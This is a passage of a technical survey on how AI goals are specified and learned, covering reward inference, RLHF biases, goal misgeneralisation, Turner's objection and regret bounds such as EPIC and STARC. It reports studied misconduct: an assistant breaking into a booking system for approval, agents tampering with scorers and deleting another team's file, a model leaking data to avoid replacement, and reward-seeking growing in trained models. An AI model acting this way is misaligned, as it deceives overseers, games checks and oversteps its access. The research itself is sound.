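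Knowing Alice's favourite flight doesn't reveal how she ranks the others. The agent offers her two objectives, one of which would pick a cheap overnight flight and the other an expensive daytime flight. Neither is the flight she wants most, but her choice shows what she thinks of flying at night. The agent picks the question with the greatest expected information gain, which is the agent's uncertainty about her answer minus the part that comes from noise in her answers. Without the subtraction, the agent would favour questions that Alice answers more or less at random.

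Mindermann and colleagues tested this on a choice among 100 flights and on a grid world with 20 hot or cold objects, using up to 20 questions and then measuring regret in 100 new environments. Even randomly chosen small questions led to lower regret than ordinary inverse reward design after as few as five answers, and well-chosen questions did better. The designer was again a simulation, with β = 0.5, and the agent assumed that value, so its model of the designer was correct by construction. In one test, the agent wrongly assumed that the reward was a simple weighted sum of features when it depended on combinations of them, and the agent became confident in its answer but still had high regret. The method also cannot learn the weight of a feature that never appears in the design environment, so it would not have helped with lava.

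Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018), in *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, did test people. A change that fixes a robot's behaviour in one environment often spoils it in another, so they let designers write a separate objective for each environment. The agent then looks for one intended goal that explains them all:

P(w | w̃₁, …, w̃ₙ) ∝ P(w) × P(w̃₁ | w, M̃₁) × … × P(w̃ₙ | w, M̃ₙ).

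Thirty people designed rewards for five grid worlds, and sixty did so for a robot arm moving around a table, a vase and a person. Everyone used both methods, designing a separate reward for each environment and writing one objective for all of them. On average, separate design took 51.4% less time and led to 69.8% less regret in new environments. Participants also rated it as much easier. To check whether the inference alone explained the gain, Ratner and colleagues also applied it to the single joint objective. This reduced the joint objective's regret in the grid worlds, but separate design still did better.

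In follow-up experiments with five terrain types in total, separate design did better than joint design when each environment contained three or four of them. It did no better when each contained only two, which made the task easy with either method, or all five, which left nothing to divide up. With three, seven or nine environments, separate design still gave lower regret but no longer saved a significant amount of time.

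The participants saw the route the robot was supposed to take and adjusted sliders for features that the researchers had already listed. The studies therefore measured how well people turn a known behaviour into numbers. Participants could not forget a feature such as lava, because they did not have to think of it themselves. The formula also treats the designer's errors in different environments as independent. If someone overlooks the same thing every time, the agent will count one oversight as several pieces of evidence and become too sure of the wrong goal.

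### When behaviour cannot reveal the goal

All these methods require the agent to have the right model of the designer's errors. The exponential formula describes someone who makes worse mistakes less often, but real people also err in systematic ways. In the talk *Implications of Human Model Misspecification for Alignment* (Dragan, 2024), Anca Dragan, who helped develop inverse reward design, argues that staying uncertain about the reward protects an agent from coincidences in its training data but not from systematically biased feedback. Suppose an assistant has to book a table at a full restaurant. It breaks into the booking system and replaces somebody else's name with its user's. The user sees a reservation and gives a thumbs up.

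*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves that an agent cannot discover such biases from people's behaviour alone, however long it watches. The paper describes a person using a reward function R, which is what the person wants, and a planner p, which turns wants into behaviour and contains all the person's biases. The person's policy is p(R). The theorem is that for every policy and every reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function. This is true because one possible planner outputs the policy whatever the reward.

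Someone who walks around the flower bed every morning may like flowers and plan well, or may want to trample them and plan so badly that they always do the opposite of what they want. More observation doesn't help, because the theorem holds even if the agent knows exactly what the person would do in every state. Without some assumption about how the person plans, any policy the agent adopts will have at least half the greatest possible regret under some reward function.

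Scientists usually deal with this kind of ambiguity by preferring the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs the planner and reward, and show that some absurd explanations are close to the simplest possible. One is that the person wants nothing and just follows the policy. Another is that the person wants only to do whatever they do. Reversing both the planner and the reward also leaves the behaviour unchanged and adds almost nothing to the program, so simplicity cannot distinguish a person's goal from its opposite.

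They also conjecture that the sensible explanation is more complex than the absurd ones, because it has to record the size of every human bias and many debatable judgements about what counts as a bias. One objection is that the absurd explanations contain a full description of the person's behaviour, and the shortest way to generate that behaviour might be through the person's real wants and biases. The sensible explanation would then be about as simple as any other. An argument like theirs would also suggest that simplicity cannot separate the laws of physics from the initial state of the universe, which few physicists would accept. But this objection does not affect the reversed pair.

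Armstrong and Mindermann think the problem might still be solvable. People constantly judge what others want and where they go wrong, and their judgements often agree. People must therefore share some beliefs about wants and rationality that nobody could have learned from behaviour alone, which the paper calls normative assumptions. A few of these might be enough to infer the rest from data. One approach they consider promising starts with a planner that is rational apart from noise, then adjusts it to fit the behaviour of a person with systematic biases.

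Inverse reward design also makes a normative assumption. If we replace w* with −w* and β with −β, the formula gives the same probabilities. The agent therefore can't use the data to distinguish a designer who wants the flowers spared and tends to choose well from one who wants them crushed and tends to choose badly. It rules out the second designer only because its programmers assumed that β is positive, which is a safe assumption about nearly everyone.

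### How wrong the model can be

No model of human error will be exactly right, so it matters how much a small mistake in the model can distort the inferred reward. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong and Bhatia (2022) prove that a small, adversarially chosen bias in behaviour can make the error in the inferred reward arbitrarily large. They also identify conditions under which the error in the reward grows at most in proportion to the error in the model. Under those conditions, a more accurate model of human error leads to better inferences, but a guarantee for a real designer would require evidence that the conditions hold.

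A person's bias can even help an agent learn their preferences, if the agent models the bias correctly. In an example from *Human irrationality* (2021), two rewards lie near a dangerous hole. A rational person stays away from both, whichever is larger, so they reveal nothing about which one they prefer. An over-optimistic person takes the risk and heads for the larger one. An agent that knows about the optimism learns which reward the person prefers, while one that assumes the person is rational may conclude that they don't mind the hole.

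What an agent can infer also depends on how it assumes people improve with practice. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) studies people who are still learning to get what they want. If the agent assumes only that their average regret shrinks to zero, it can identify their preferred action in each state but, in general, can't infer anything about how they rank the others. If it assumes that they choose better actions exponentially more often, as in the formula with β, it can bound the error in the whole inferred reward. The bound depends on how often they visited each state, so here too the agent learns least about situations that rarely came up.

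### Errors in human comparisons

Chatbot developers rarely write a reward by hand. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, and a program fits a reward function to their choices. This fitted function is the written objective. The standard method assumes that people prefer answer 1 to answer 2 with probability σ(β(r₁ − r₂)), where r₁ and r₂ are the answers' rewards, σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1, and β is the same for every comparison.

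*Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) shows how a reward fitted to people's comparisons can rank answers wrongly. People may split evenly between two answers because the answers are about equally good, or because one has a serious flaw that is hard to notice. The standard method treats both cases as a small difference in reward. Suppose A is better than B and B is better than C, but the flaws in B and C are hard to spot next to A. People prefer A to B 60% of the time, A to C 60%, and B to C 88%. Every majority is right, yet the fitted reward puts B first because B beats C by such a wide margin. Collecting more comparisons of the same kind only makes the wrong ranking more certain.

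In a result close to Armstrong and Mindermann's, Xing also proves that comparisons alone cannot separate what people value from how closely they looked and which answers they favour by default. Even when the sign of a difference can be learned, halving people's attention roughly quadruples the number of comparisons needed to learn it. In votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose between different chatbots' answers, Xing found circular patterns that exceeded sampling noise and that no single reward function could reproduce.

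Some responses may not express a preference at all. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi et al., 2026) examined two sets of human feedback and found that annotators' inconsistencies were skewed in particular directions instead of cancelling out. Removing the most inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. A routine decision about whose answers to keep can therefore substantially change the written objective, although this result doesn't prove that the remaining annotators were right.

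A natural response is to give each comparison its own β. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, ask a language model to estimate the probability D that a cognitive bias influenced a person's choice, and then set

β = σ(k(θ − D)),

where θ is a threshold and k controls how sharply trust falls around it. With k = 10 and θ = 0.5, a choice that is 10% likely to be biased gets a β of 0.98, and one that is 90% likely gets 0.02. They trained models on data in which biased choices outnumbered sound ones by three to one. Models trained with the adjusted β picked the unbiased answer more often than models trained without it, and did not get worse at unrelated tasks. But the researchers had simulated the biased choices, and they used questions with known answers to choose k and θ. The method therefore works where somebody can already say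 what a sound judgement looks like, which is a normative assumption in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense.

*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) addresses the problem by modelling what people believe the AI did. The diner gave a thumbs up because they thought the booking was honest. An agent that knew this could take the approval as evidence about honest bookings and learn nothing in favour of break-ins. The paper proves that if the model of the person's beliefs is rich enough, the ambiguity about their goals disappears. The agent doesn't need to know the true belief model, only a complete one that covers it. The paper suggests building such a model from the internal representations of large pretrained AI systems, but whether these would cover what real evaluators believe is an open question.

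## From the written objective to the goal a system learns

In the courtyard, a robot that headed for green doors received the same reward during training as one that headed for the office. No improvement to the reward function would have changed that, because it already rewarded going to the office. This kind of error arises in the training stage, T(r̂ | r̃).

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) defines a training environment as ambiguous between two objectives if both have the same optimal policies in every situation that occurs in training. For example, if people label an AI system's training data and every label is correct, the environment is ambiguous between "predict the correct label" and "predict the label a person would give". These objectives differ only when a person would make a mistake. The paper proves that training in an ambiguous environment may produce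 a system that competently pursues the wrong objective in new situations, which is called goal misgeneralisation.

Arguments about power-seeking often start from the whole set of goals that fit the training data, but specifying T also requires a probability for each goal. The reward does not determine these probabilities, because every goal in the set earns the same reward on that data. They depend on the training data, the network's architecture, the order of training and chance.

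### CoinRun and the false expert

CoinRun is a simple video game in which an agent starts at the left end of a level, dodges enemies and obstacles, and collects a coin. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) used it for one of the first experimental demonstrations of goal misgeneralisation. Throughout training, the coin lay at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. The agent earned 10 points for collecting it and none for anything else. When the researchers then moved the coin to random places, the agent still avoided the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

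An agent that only runs right will touch some coins by accident, so its success rate can be misleading. In a later version of the experiment, *CoinRun* (2023), the trained agent got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, but a baseline agent got it in 55.50%. The trained agent may have scored slightly higher just because it was better at avoiding monsters and lava.

Langosco and colleagues also tested whether the agent was running to the right or to the wall. They made the end wall permeable, and in all 114 cases where the agent reached the wall, it ran straight through. The training method also produces a "critic", a part of the system that estimates how much reward is still to come. Its estimates were highest just in front of the wall, and a visible coin made no discernible difference to them. A single reward had therefore produced two different proxies in one system, and a designer who inferred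 the agent's goal from its critic would have been wrong.

Researchers at Google DeepMind found another example by accident. *How undesired goals can arise with correct rewards* (Shah, Krakovna and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that had to visit coloured spheres in the correct order. During training, an expert visited them correctly, and the agent learned to follow the expert. The researchers then replaced the expert with one that visited the spheres in the wrong order. The agent followed that one too, and kept following it despite receiving negative reward that it could observe.

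### How much data is enough

A few informative situations can remove the ambiguity. Langosco and colleagues found that the CoinRun agent missed far fewer coins when 2% of training levels had randomly placed coins, and that more randomisation helped further. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) replicated the experiment and found that spreading the coins over the rightmost 20% of each level was enough for the agent to find coins anywhere. A maze task needed more variety. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find cheese in the top right corner, then widened the area where the cheese could appear. The agent kept relying on location until that area was quite large.

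Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, prove when rare situations can fail to correct a system. They scale rewards so that the total in any situation lies between 0 and 1, and define:

- α, the share of training situations in which pursuing the proxy can cost more than C, judged by the true goal. In the rest, pursuing the proxy costs nothing.
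- β, the share of such situations after deployment.
- ε, how far below the best possible average reward training may stop.

If α ≤ ε, some policy is near-optimal in training but fully pursues the proxy after deployment, where it loses more than βC on average. Suppose 1% of training courtyards have a green-doored shed, and training stops within 0.01 of the best average. A green-door robot can then pass as near-optimal. If 90% of real courtyards have a shed and the robot loses more than 0.5 in each of them, its average loss is above 0.45. The theorem proves only that such a policy exists. Training may not find it, and the CoinRun agents did learn from rare levels.

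Their remedy is to let an adversary choose the training situations, looking for those where the agent's regret is highest. If the agent ignores the cheese, for example, the adversary moves it away from the corner. Any policy within ε of the best possible worst-case regret then stays within ε of the best average reward after deployment, provided the adversary could have chosen every situation that arises there. In experiments, current versions of this method reduced misgeneralisation compared with ordinary training but did not eliminate it. The method also needs a reward that is correct in the unusual situations the adversary finds, which is where errors in the written objective are most likely.

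### Architecture and the order of training

When the training data are consistent with two goals, the network's tendencies help determine which one it learns. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, generalising by colour rather than shape. But Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, found that shape usually influenced their agents more than colour did. Although both groups trained networks on images of mazes with the same algorithm, a designer could not safely have applied a rule from one experiment to the other.

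Brown and Young came close to measuring T directly. They trained agents to reach an object of a given colour and shape, in some cases followed by a second object in a second stage. Some mazes also contained a distractor that earned no reward. They then offered all 298 agents each of the 276 possible pairs from a set of 24 objects, 100 times per pair. For the 108 agents trained without distractors, they fitted a single score per object using some of the pairs. In about 90% of the remaining pairs, the scores correctly predicted which object an agent would choose more often. Training did not require such consistent preferences, so their presence is some evidence that it makes sense to describe a trained system by an r̂.

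Goals from the first stage often survived the second. Brown and Young explain this with a model in which each colour and shape has a value, and training on an object raises the values of its features until their sum reaches a target. Take a simplified version, where every value starts at 0, the target is 1 and all features are equally noticeable:

| | Red | Cross | Ring |
|---|---|---|---|
| After training on red crosses | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
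| After further training on red rings | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

The second stage adds only 0.25 to the value of each feature, because a red ring is already worth 0.5 when the stage begins. A red cross is now worth 1.25 and a red ring 1, so the agent prefers its old goal to the one it was just rewarded for. If the second stage had used blue rings, the value of "ring" would have reached 0.5.

The full model uses the same 57 parameters for all 298 agents and allows some features to be more noticeable than others. After Brown and Young fitted it to agents with one training stage, it successfully predicted the preferences of agents with two. A version that ignored the order of the stages did almost as well, so order had a real but fairly small effect overall. They trained each agent only once, so the experiment provides little evidence about how much chance contributes to T.

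### Whether any goal can be implemented exactly

Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, argue that a trained model almost surely fails to satisfy its objective exactly, however well the designer wrote it. They split the shortfall into three parts:

- Approximation error is the gap between the best possible system and the best one that the network could represent.
- Estimation error is the further loss from fitting a limited set of training data instead of the situations the system will really meet.
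- Optimisation error is the further loss because training stops before it finds the best fit to the data.

Suppose we score systems by their loss in the real world, where lower is better. The best possible system scores 0.10, the best system the network could represent scores 0.12, the one that best fits the training data scores 0.20, and the one that training actually produces scores 0.23. The three errors are the differences between successive scores, which are 0.02, 0.08 and 0.03. To remove them all, a developer would need an unlimited network, training data that match the real world perfectly, and unlimited computing power.

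Maier and colleagues treat each error as at least zero, but the third can be negative, because stopping training early can produce a system that does better in the real world than the best fit to the training data. The total shortfall can't be negative, and for large networks in open-ended settings it is hard to see how it could be exactly zero. In a problem as small as the courtyard, however, a program can find the best policy for r̃ exactly.

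A goal could still be implemented exactly when the three errors are above zero, because they measure lost performance, whereas two goals are the same if they rank policies in the same way. A chess program that loses to a stronger one may still have winning as its only goal. A total error of zero would not prove that the goal was right either, because a robot that undervalues flowers still takes the best route until somebody closes the path. Maier and colleagues recognise part of this distinction. They say that approximation and optimisation errors leave the learning objective unchanged, while limited data change the objective itself. The green-door robot is a case of limited data.

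An exact match in every environment may still be so unlikely that K(r* | r*) is close to zero for any ambitious system, but the safety condition doesn't require an exact match.

### Turner's objection

*Reward is not the optimization target* questions whether to expect r̂ to resemble the reward, since a reward can strengthen routines without becoming the system's goal. Turner calls an agent a reward optimiser if it would reliably choose getting the reward without completing the task over completing the task without getting the reward. Suppose a person presses a button whenever a robot puts trash away, and the robot discovers that the button produces the reward. Turner sees no reason for the robot to seize the button. Thoughts about the button did not lead to past rewards, so training has not strengthened them, and a robot that wants to put trash away would have reason to avoid becoming one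 that wants to press buttons.

A common reply is that training selects whichever systems get the most reward, so it will eventually produce systems that seek reward. Turner thinks the same argument would also predict systems that seek anything that coincides with reward in training. If the target is the only red object in training, selecting for reward selects equally for reaching red objects. Some theorems guarantee convergence to a reward-maximising policy, but they assume that the agent explores thoroughly, and a real robot that tried every action would soon destroy itself.

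If Turner is right, T assigns little probability to "maximise the reward signal" and much more to goals that correlated with reward in training. T also depends on what the system already tended to do when it received the rewards, so the same r̃ can produce different goals in systems with different histories. A designer would then do better to ask which habits a reward will strengthen than whether maximising that reward would be safe.

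Turner limits the argument to methods that adjust an agent's behaviour directly, without a model of the world, and had not analysed language models that receive reinforcement learning after pretraining. Turner also accepts that an agent could come to value reward if thinking about reward had helped it get reward. This exception could matter a lot for language models, which are trained on text about rewards and graders before they receive any reward.

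### Candidate outcomes

Kokotajlo (2025), in *AI Goals Forecast*, lists the goals that a hypothetical future system called Agent-3 might learn. Agent-3 is an automated research engineer, and its developers train it mainly on technical tasks and partly on a written specification of how it should behave. Kokotajlo and two colleagues each estimated how likely it is that each kind of goal would feature prominently in Agent-3's behaviour:

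| Kind of goal | Example | Kokotajlo and two colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| The written specification | Follows the text even where its authors meant something else | 25%, 5%, 40% |
| What the developers intended | Follows their intentions even where the text differs | 15%, 30%, 40% |
| A distorted version of either | Treats "be honest" as permitting misleading truths | 70%, 40%, 50% |
| Reward | Does whatever would score well | 50%, 5%, 20% |
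| Proxies and generally useful goals | Gathers resources for their own sake | 50%, 80%, 50% |
| Something else | Acts like an AI from science fiction | 50%, 90%, 50% |
| Different goals in different contexts | Obeys explicit prohibitions and otherwise seeks reward | 80%, 90%, 80% |
| A balance between several goals | Weighs the specification against reward | 40%, 90%, 80% |

Several goals can be prominent at once, so the columns add up to far more than 100% and the numbers are not a distribution over r̂. They are also guesses, and the three forecasters disagree by a factor of ten about reward. The list is still useful for deciding what to test. It separates a specification from the scores that a system receives in training, which may differ even though the designer supplies both. It also includes systems whose goal depends on the context, which a test in only one context would miss.

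### Experiments on language models

The most direct way to estimate T is to train models on a known objective and see what they do in other settings. *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar, 2026) describes a version of CoinRun for language models. The researchers turned school maths problems into multiple-choice questions and rewarded models for picking the right option. In one version of the training set, the right option was always A. Every reward was correct, but a model could earn the same reward by solving the problems or by always choosing A. A control group trained on the same questions with the options shuffled.

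On 135 new questions with shuffled options, the small model Qwen2.5-1.5B picked A 99% of the time after the biased training and got 26% right, about chance level. Its control picked A 33% of the time and got 67% right. Llama 3.1-8B failed in a similar way, but the larger Qwen2.5 models mostly kept solving the problems. Results also varied between runs of the same model that differed only in random seed, but with at most three runs per model, the experiment can't precisely estimate how likely each outcome is.

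Some models could still do the maths. According to another language model acting as judge, in about 66% of the biased Qwen2.5-3B model's answers the written reasoning supported the right solution but the model selected a wrong option. A simpler check of the final number in the reasoning found this mismatch in only 19% of answers, so the true rate is uncertain.

The habit also spread beyond maths. On 50 unrelated general-knowledge questions, Qwen2.5-1.5B's average rate of choosing A rose from 27% to 77%. Mishra and colleagues then gave the model a choice between a harmful option and honest work. It chose the harmful option in 84% of 50 samples when that option was A, and never when it was B. A tester who saw only the version with the harmful option as A might have concluded that the model had harmful aims. The researchers compare this with emergent misalignment, in which narrow training on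 harmful material makes a model misbehave more broadly, although their own training data contained nothing harmful or incorrect. A further 200 training steps with shuffled options undid much of the damage on maths, but two of the three Qwen2.5-1.5B runs still chose A on about 84% of the general-knowledge questions.

Earlier training can also determine what a model learns from later training. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) started with two copies of a model. They trained one on documents that explained certain cheese preferences, such as liking cream cheese more than Brie, by a concern for affordability, and the other on documents that explained the same preferences by a liking for American things. They then trained both copies on those preferences. Afterwards, the first copy preferred cheaper items in areas such as art and transport, while the second took more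 pro-American positions on political questions.

They also tried this approach on a safety problem. A model working as a company's email agent discovers that it may be replaced and could prevent this by doing harm, such as leaking company data. Training on documents that explain the reasons behind the model's specification, and then on ordinary conversations, cut the rate of harmful behaviour from 68% to 5% in one model and from 54% to 7% in another. Training without the documents, on conversations that included written reasoning, left rates of 48% and 14%. With much more conversation data, though, this simpler method caught up in the second model. The designer supplies the documents, so they are part of r̃, and they can resolve an ambiguity that examples of good behaviour leave open.

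### What cheating rates reveal

Outsiders usually can't repeat a company's training, so they test the finished models. The AI safety company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026, and it includes a test of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Cheating includes tampering with the scoring system and crossing boundaries that the agent should respect. In one case, an agent that had to free up space in shared storage deleted a large file that another team was still using. The test covers 20 models and averages results over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%, and its Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8%, as Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*.

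These figures show that current training methods lead to very different behaviour, but the spread between models isn't an estimate of T. Each model comes from its own training process with its own written objective, so each result is a single draw from a different distribution. Tests can also miss cheating. UK AISI, the British government's AI security institute, treats its rates as lower bounds because the language model it uses to look for cheating in agents' reasoning and actions may miss some cases.

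Even a perfect count of cheating would only partly identify a model's goal. A model that never considers how anyone will score it may still cheat often because of a narrow habit, such as always skipping difficult software tests. If a model rarely cheats, it may value honest work, or it may want approval and believe that someone is checking. Shah and colleagues similarly note that a deceptive system clever enough to know it would be penalised for misbehaving acts during training just as the intended system would. Apollo Research's *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) adds that seeking a grader's approval and pursuing the intended goal lead to identical behaviour whenever the grader rewards what the designers intended.

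One way to separate these goals is to change what a model believes about its grader. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, did this with two copies of the same model. One copy trained on invented documents in which graders reward one style of code while OpenAI's leadership prefers another. The other copy read the reverse. The "grader gap" is the difference between the two copies in how often they use a given style:

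grader gap = rate when the grader favours the style − rate when the leadership favours it.

If one copy uses the style 90% of the time and the other 10%, the gap is 80 percentage points in the grader's favour. Comparing the two matters because a single copy might adopt a style only because the documents mentioned it, or because it inferred that users would like it too.

The researchers applied the method to successive versions of OpenAI's o3 model, saved during reinforcement learning and without safety training. The gap tended to grow during training, while the models' preferences between other authorities changed much less. In tests where a model could finish a task only by breaking a promise, the late version's honesty also depended far more on what it believed graders rewarded. To check the measure, the researchers applied it to a version of gpt-oss-120b that another group had trained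 to cheat. Its average gap on one coding style was 86 points, versus 33 for the original model.

This is evidence against extending Turner's argument to language models without changes, since reinforcement learning made these models more responsive to graders. It doesn't show that reward became their main goal. Højmark and colleagues count a model as reward-seeking whether it values approval for its own sake or as a means to something else, such as avoiding modification, and those two goals could lead to very different behaviour once nobody is grading. The method also compares only authorities that the researchers thought to set against each other, so it would not reveal a goal they hadn't considered.

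## When a nearly correct reward guarantees a nearly optimal result

An ambitious system will almost never have exactly the intended goal, so we need to know how much worse an error of a given size can make the result. We can answer this with a three-line proof in the simplest case, where r̂ gives nearly the right number for every state.

### The basic bound

Suppose r̂(s) and r*(s) differ by at most ε in every state s. The value of a policy is a discounted sum of rewards, so switching from one reward function to the other changes the value of any policy by at most ε + γε + γ²ε + … = ε/(1 − γ). Let π* be the best policy for r* and π̂ the best policy for r̂. Then

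V(π*; r*) ≤ V(π*; r̂) + ε/(1 − γ)

≤ V(π̂; r̂) + ε/(1 − γ)

≤ V(π̂; r*) + 2ε/(1 − γ).

The first and third lines switch reward functions, which changes the policy's value by at most ε/(1 − γ) each time. The second line holds because no policy scores higher on r̂ than π̂ does. The regret of π̂ is therefore at most 2ε/(1 − γ).

If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, the highest possible value is 100. With ε = 0.01, regret is at most 2, or 2% of that value. With γ = 0.999, regret is at most 20 out of 1,000, which is also 2%.

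The bound can't be improved without further assumptions. Suppose a system must choose one of two rooms and stay there, and r* is 0.51 per step in the first room and 0.49 in the second. If r̂ is 0.50 in both, the system may pick the second room. It then loses 0.02 per step, which adds up to exactly 2.

The regret is at most 2 from every state π̂ reaches, because π̂ is also the best policy for r̂ from that state and the same proof applies. This rules out a delayed disaster. A bound that held only at the start would allow one, because discounting makes the loss of all reward after about 390 steps count as a loss of only 2 at the start.

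*STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) proves a more general version that covers systems that do not fully maximise r̂. If one policy scores at least as high as another under r̂, switching from the second to the first loses at most 2ε/(1 − γ) under r*. For example, a policy that scores higher under r̂ than leaving the robot in the depot can be worse than leaving it there by at most that amount.

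In practice, the bound is often much larger than the actual regret. The designer who forgets the flowers makes an error of 5 in one state, so with γ = 0.9 the bound is 100, while the actual regret is 4.1. The next-best policy is only 0.81 worse than taking the paved path, so the bound guarantees that the robot takes that path only if every reward is within about 0.04 of r*.

### From one system to a distribution of systems

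The bound extends to K by direct deduction. Let the worst-state error of a system be the largest difference between its r̂ and r* in any state, and let ε now be the average of this error over the systems that K might produce. Each system's regret is at most 2/(1 − γ) times its own worst-state error. Averaging both sides gives

expected regret ≤ 2ε/(1 − γ).

Markov's inequality then limits the chance of a large loss. If a quantity is never negative and its average is m, it can reach t or more with probability at most m/t, since otherwise the average would be higher. So

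P(regret ≥ t) ≤ 2ε / ((1 − γ)t).

With ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, expected regret is at most 2, and a loss of 30 or more has a probability of at most 2/30, or about 6.7%.

A procedure with small expected regret may still be unacceptably risky. For example, one procedure might produce systems that always lose 2, while another produces systems that lose nothing 49 times out of 50 and everything the other time. Both have an expected regret of 2, and both are possible with an average worst-state error of 0.01. If losing everything is irreversible, few people would be indifferent between them.

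Markov's inequality limits the chance of losing 30 or more to 1% only if the average error is at most 0.0015. Bounding the tail of K directly is more efficient. If K puts at least 99% of its probability on goals with a worst-state error of at most 0.1, the chance that regret exceeds 20 is at most 1%, however bad the remaining goals are.

### Why the raw difference misleads

The worst-state error depends on which of many equivalent reward functions we write down. If r̂ is r* multiplied by 3, the two differ by 20 at the office and the bound is 400, although the regret is zero.

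Small differences between reward functions can also be misleading. Skalse and colleagues point out that if we shrink a reward function towards zero, it gets as close as we like to its own negative, yet the two rank policies in opposite orders. The basic bound still holds in this case, but the shrunken function has such a narrow range of values that even a policy with tiny regret can be the worst one possible. So an ε is only informative when we compare it with the range of values that r* makes possible.

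Potential shaping also leaves the ranking of policies unchanged, even though it changed the reward for some moves in the courtyard by as much as 4. *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) proves that no other kind of added reward is guaranteed to preserve the best policy unless we know more about the environment.

For example, suppose the designer adds a bonus of 3 for each move from the first stretch of path to the second, to encourage progress. Delivering the parcel by the path is now worth 10.8, but shuttling between the two stretches forever is worth 14.2. Ng and colleagues traced some well-known bugs in reward design to bonuses that are not potential-based. A potential of 3.33 on the second stretch would also add 3 for entering it, but would subtract 3.33 for leaving. Because the penalty comes at least one step later, discounting reduces it to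 3 for an immediate return, so shuttling back and forth gains nothing from the bonus.

### EPIC

A useful distance between goals should not change under rescaling or shaping. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) proposed such a distance, EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison), which is computed in two steps.

The first step puts each reward function into a standard form that removes shaping:

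C(r)(s, a, s′) = r(s, a, s′) + E[ γ r(s′, A, S′) − r(s, A, S′) − γ r(S, A, S′) ].

The states S and S′ and the action A are drawn at random from distributions the user chooses. If a potential raises the reward for entering s′, it lowers the average reward for leaving s′ by a matching amount, and the two changes cancel. When the reward depends only on the state the robot enters, as it does in the courtyard, the formula just subtracts the average reward.

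The second step measures the correlation ρ between the two standardised functions over a "coverage distribution" of moves:

EPIC distance = √((1 − ρ)/2).

Correlation ignores scale, so tripling a reward has no effect. The distance is 0 for a perfect correlation, about 0.7 for unrelated rewards and 1 for opposite ones. Here is how five objectives compare with r* in the courtyard, if all nine states are equally likely at both ends of a move:

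| Objective | Largest difference on any move | EPIC distance | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| r* multiplied by 3 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| r* with the earlier potential shaping | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Flower penalty of −1 instead of −5 | 4 | 0.17 | 0 |
| Flowers forgotten | 5 | 0.22 | 4.1 |
| All signs flipped | 20 | 1 | 58.1 |

The last robot parks in the flower bed for good.

Gleave and colleagues prove that

regret ≤ 16 κ ‖r*‖ × EPIC distance / (1 − γ),

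where ‖r*‖ is the overall size of r*, measured like the length of a vector, and κ is a coverage factor. It must be large enough that κ times the coverage probability of each move is at least the probability that the best policy for r* or for r̂ makes that move at any given time. If either policy makes a move that the coverage distribution leaves out, no κ is large enough and there is no guarantee.

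The bound proves that regret vanishes as the distance goes to zero, but it is a very poor estimate of regret. For the designer who forgets the flowers, it exceeds 10,000, even though no policy in the courtyard can have a regret above 58.1. Marklund and colleagues cite the bound as an example of a result that only compares performance with the best case. Its main advantage is that the distance does not depend on how the environment responds to actions. The EPIC distance can therefore reflect a missing flower penalty even when a fence blocks entry to the flower bed.

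Gleave and colleagues ran experiments in a simulated maze where an agent has to get round a wall. They learned reward functions by four methods, measured how far each was from the true reward, and then trained new agents on each one. Two of the learned rewards had distances of 0.036 and 0.069, and agents trained on them scored −5.5 and −5.6, close to the −5.2 of agents trained on the true reward. The other two had distances of 0.57 and 0.78, and agents trained on them scored −27 and −31. The pattern was similar when they trained agents in a maze with the wall in a different place.

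*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) later found no such relationship when it tested methods that repeatedly revise a reward function on two sets of simulated control tasks. The correlation between a reward's EPIC distance from the reference reward and its benchmark score was −0.08 on one set and +0.08 on the other. One possible reason is that the study sampled moves only from a competent policy, so the distance could not reflect what a reward encouraged elsewhere. Another is that many of the differences from the reference reward did no harm.

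The first step is also difficult in practice. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) points out that EPIC evaluates learned rewards outside their training data, where their values are inaccurate.

### STARC

Skalse and colleagues object that EPIC's bound compares regret with the wrong quantity, ‖r*‖. Suppose r* gives an enormous number to an impossible move, such as jumping straight from the depot to the office. This inflates ‖r*‖ but doesn't change what the robot can achieve, so a regret that is small next to ‖r*‖ could still be nearly the largest regret possible. They prove that EPIC doesn't bound regret relative to the range of achievable values, and that it can assign a positive distance to two rewards that rank all policies identically in every environment.

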